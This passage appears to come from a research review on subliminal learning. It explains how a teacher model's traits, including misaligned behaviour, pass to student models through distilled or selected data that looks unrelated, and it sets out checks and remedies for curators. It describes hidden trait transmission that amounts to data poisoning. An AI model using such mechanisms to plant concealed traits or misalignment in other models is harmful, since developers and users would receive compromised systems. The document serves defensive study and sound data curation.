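Checking answers for correctness doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and Zhong included solutions to school mathematics problems in their datasets, after removing wrong final answers and sentences that mentioned the trait. Related traits still moved together in every condition they tested, although the difference was tiny in some.

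In most experiments, the teacher is explicitly told to be obsessed with something, so the results are weak evidence of how much an ordinary teacher passes on. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher to prefer cats instead of prompting it, the student named cats in 19.2 per cent of answers, compared with 67.7 per cent with the prompted teacher. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour, including the broad kind described in the previous section, so the concern extends beyond animal preferences.

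### What a different teacher changes

Taking answers from a teacher with a different base model from the student's removes most of the known risk, with two exceptions. Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as they normally do in an instruction-tuning dataset. They also studied subsets of real preference data selected by a model with a biased prompt. These examples changed all five students tested, including four unrelated to the selecting model, even though the examples looked unrelated to the bias. Models used to score data therefore need the same scrutiny as models used to write it.

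Changing the base model may also weaken the student, because teachers from the student's own family often produce better students. A different size from the same family may be a compromise, since Blank and colleagues found no transfer between sizes of Qwen2.5. But developers sometimes make a small model by cutting down a larger one, and this finding may not hold for such a pair.

Two models with different names can share a base, as Olmo 3's Instruct and Think versions do. A steering vector from either version helped that version predict numbers the other had written under the influence of the same trait. Blank and colleagues did not train either version on the other's numbers, so this only suggests that transfer is possible. Training a base model on outputs from its own instruct version, the usual case in instruction tuning, is similar and deserves the same caution.

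### Checks on the teacher, the data and the student

The easiest precaution is to control the teacher's prompt. Sun and colleagues deliberately taught Dromedary to follow rules that were missing from its training prompts, and a system prompt left in place by accident can have a similar effect. The record for each source should therefore include the teacher's base model and full system prompt. Before generating a large dataset, the curator should test the teacher with that same prompt for traits the student shouldn't have. A persona needed for one task should be removed before the teacher is used for unrelated tasks.

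Hu and colleagues check a dataset for teacher traits before training any student on it. They freeze the model and learn a list of numbers that replaces the system prompt and makes the dataset as predictable as possible. They then ask the model to write out its system prompt in words, and keep the sentences that best predict the data. The resulting text named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, while a language model that proposed prompts after seeing examples and scores never named it.

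The method also identified the animal in data that had left Llama students unchanged. A student's failure to pick up a trait therefore doesn't show that the data is free of it, because another model or training method might still pick it up. In mixtures with unrelated numbers, the method began to identify the animal at about the same point as students began to change. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector. In a real instruction-tuning dataset, the recovered prompt may mostly describe the visible style of the answers, so it helps to run the method on a similar dataset from a neutral teacher and compare the results.

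Tests of the trained student should use its deployment system prompt and chat template, and also try an empty prompt. They should cover related traits as well as the suspected one. Nief and colleagues found that results varied more between datasets generated with different random seeds than between training runs on the same dataset, so repeating only the training will understate the uncertainty. The control student should be trained on the same prompts, with answers from a neutral or unrelated teacher.

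*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a LoRA student's acquired traits from its weight update, using word directions calculated from the base model. The method doesn't need the training data, so it is useful for models that someone else has tuned.

Preventing the transfer is harder than testing for it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing preventive methods, such as inoculation prompting, require the curator to know which trait is being passed on. If a test finds an unwanted trait, the safest repair is to keep the prompts and generate new answers with a teacher built on a different base model.
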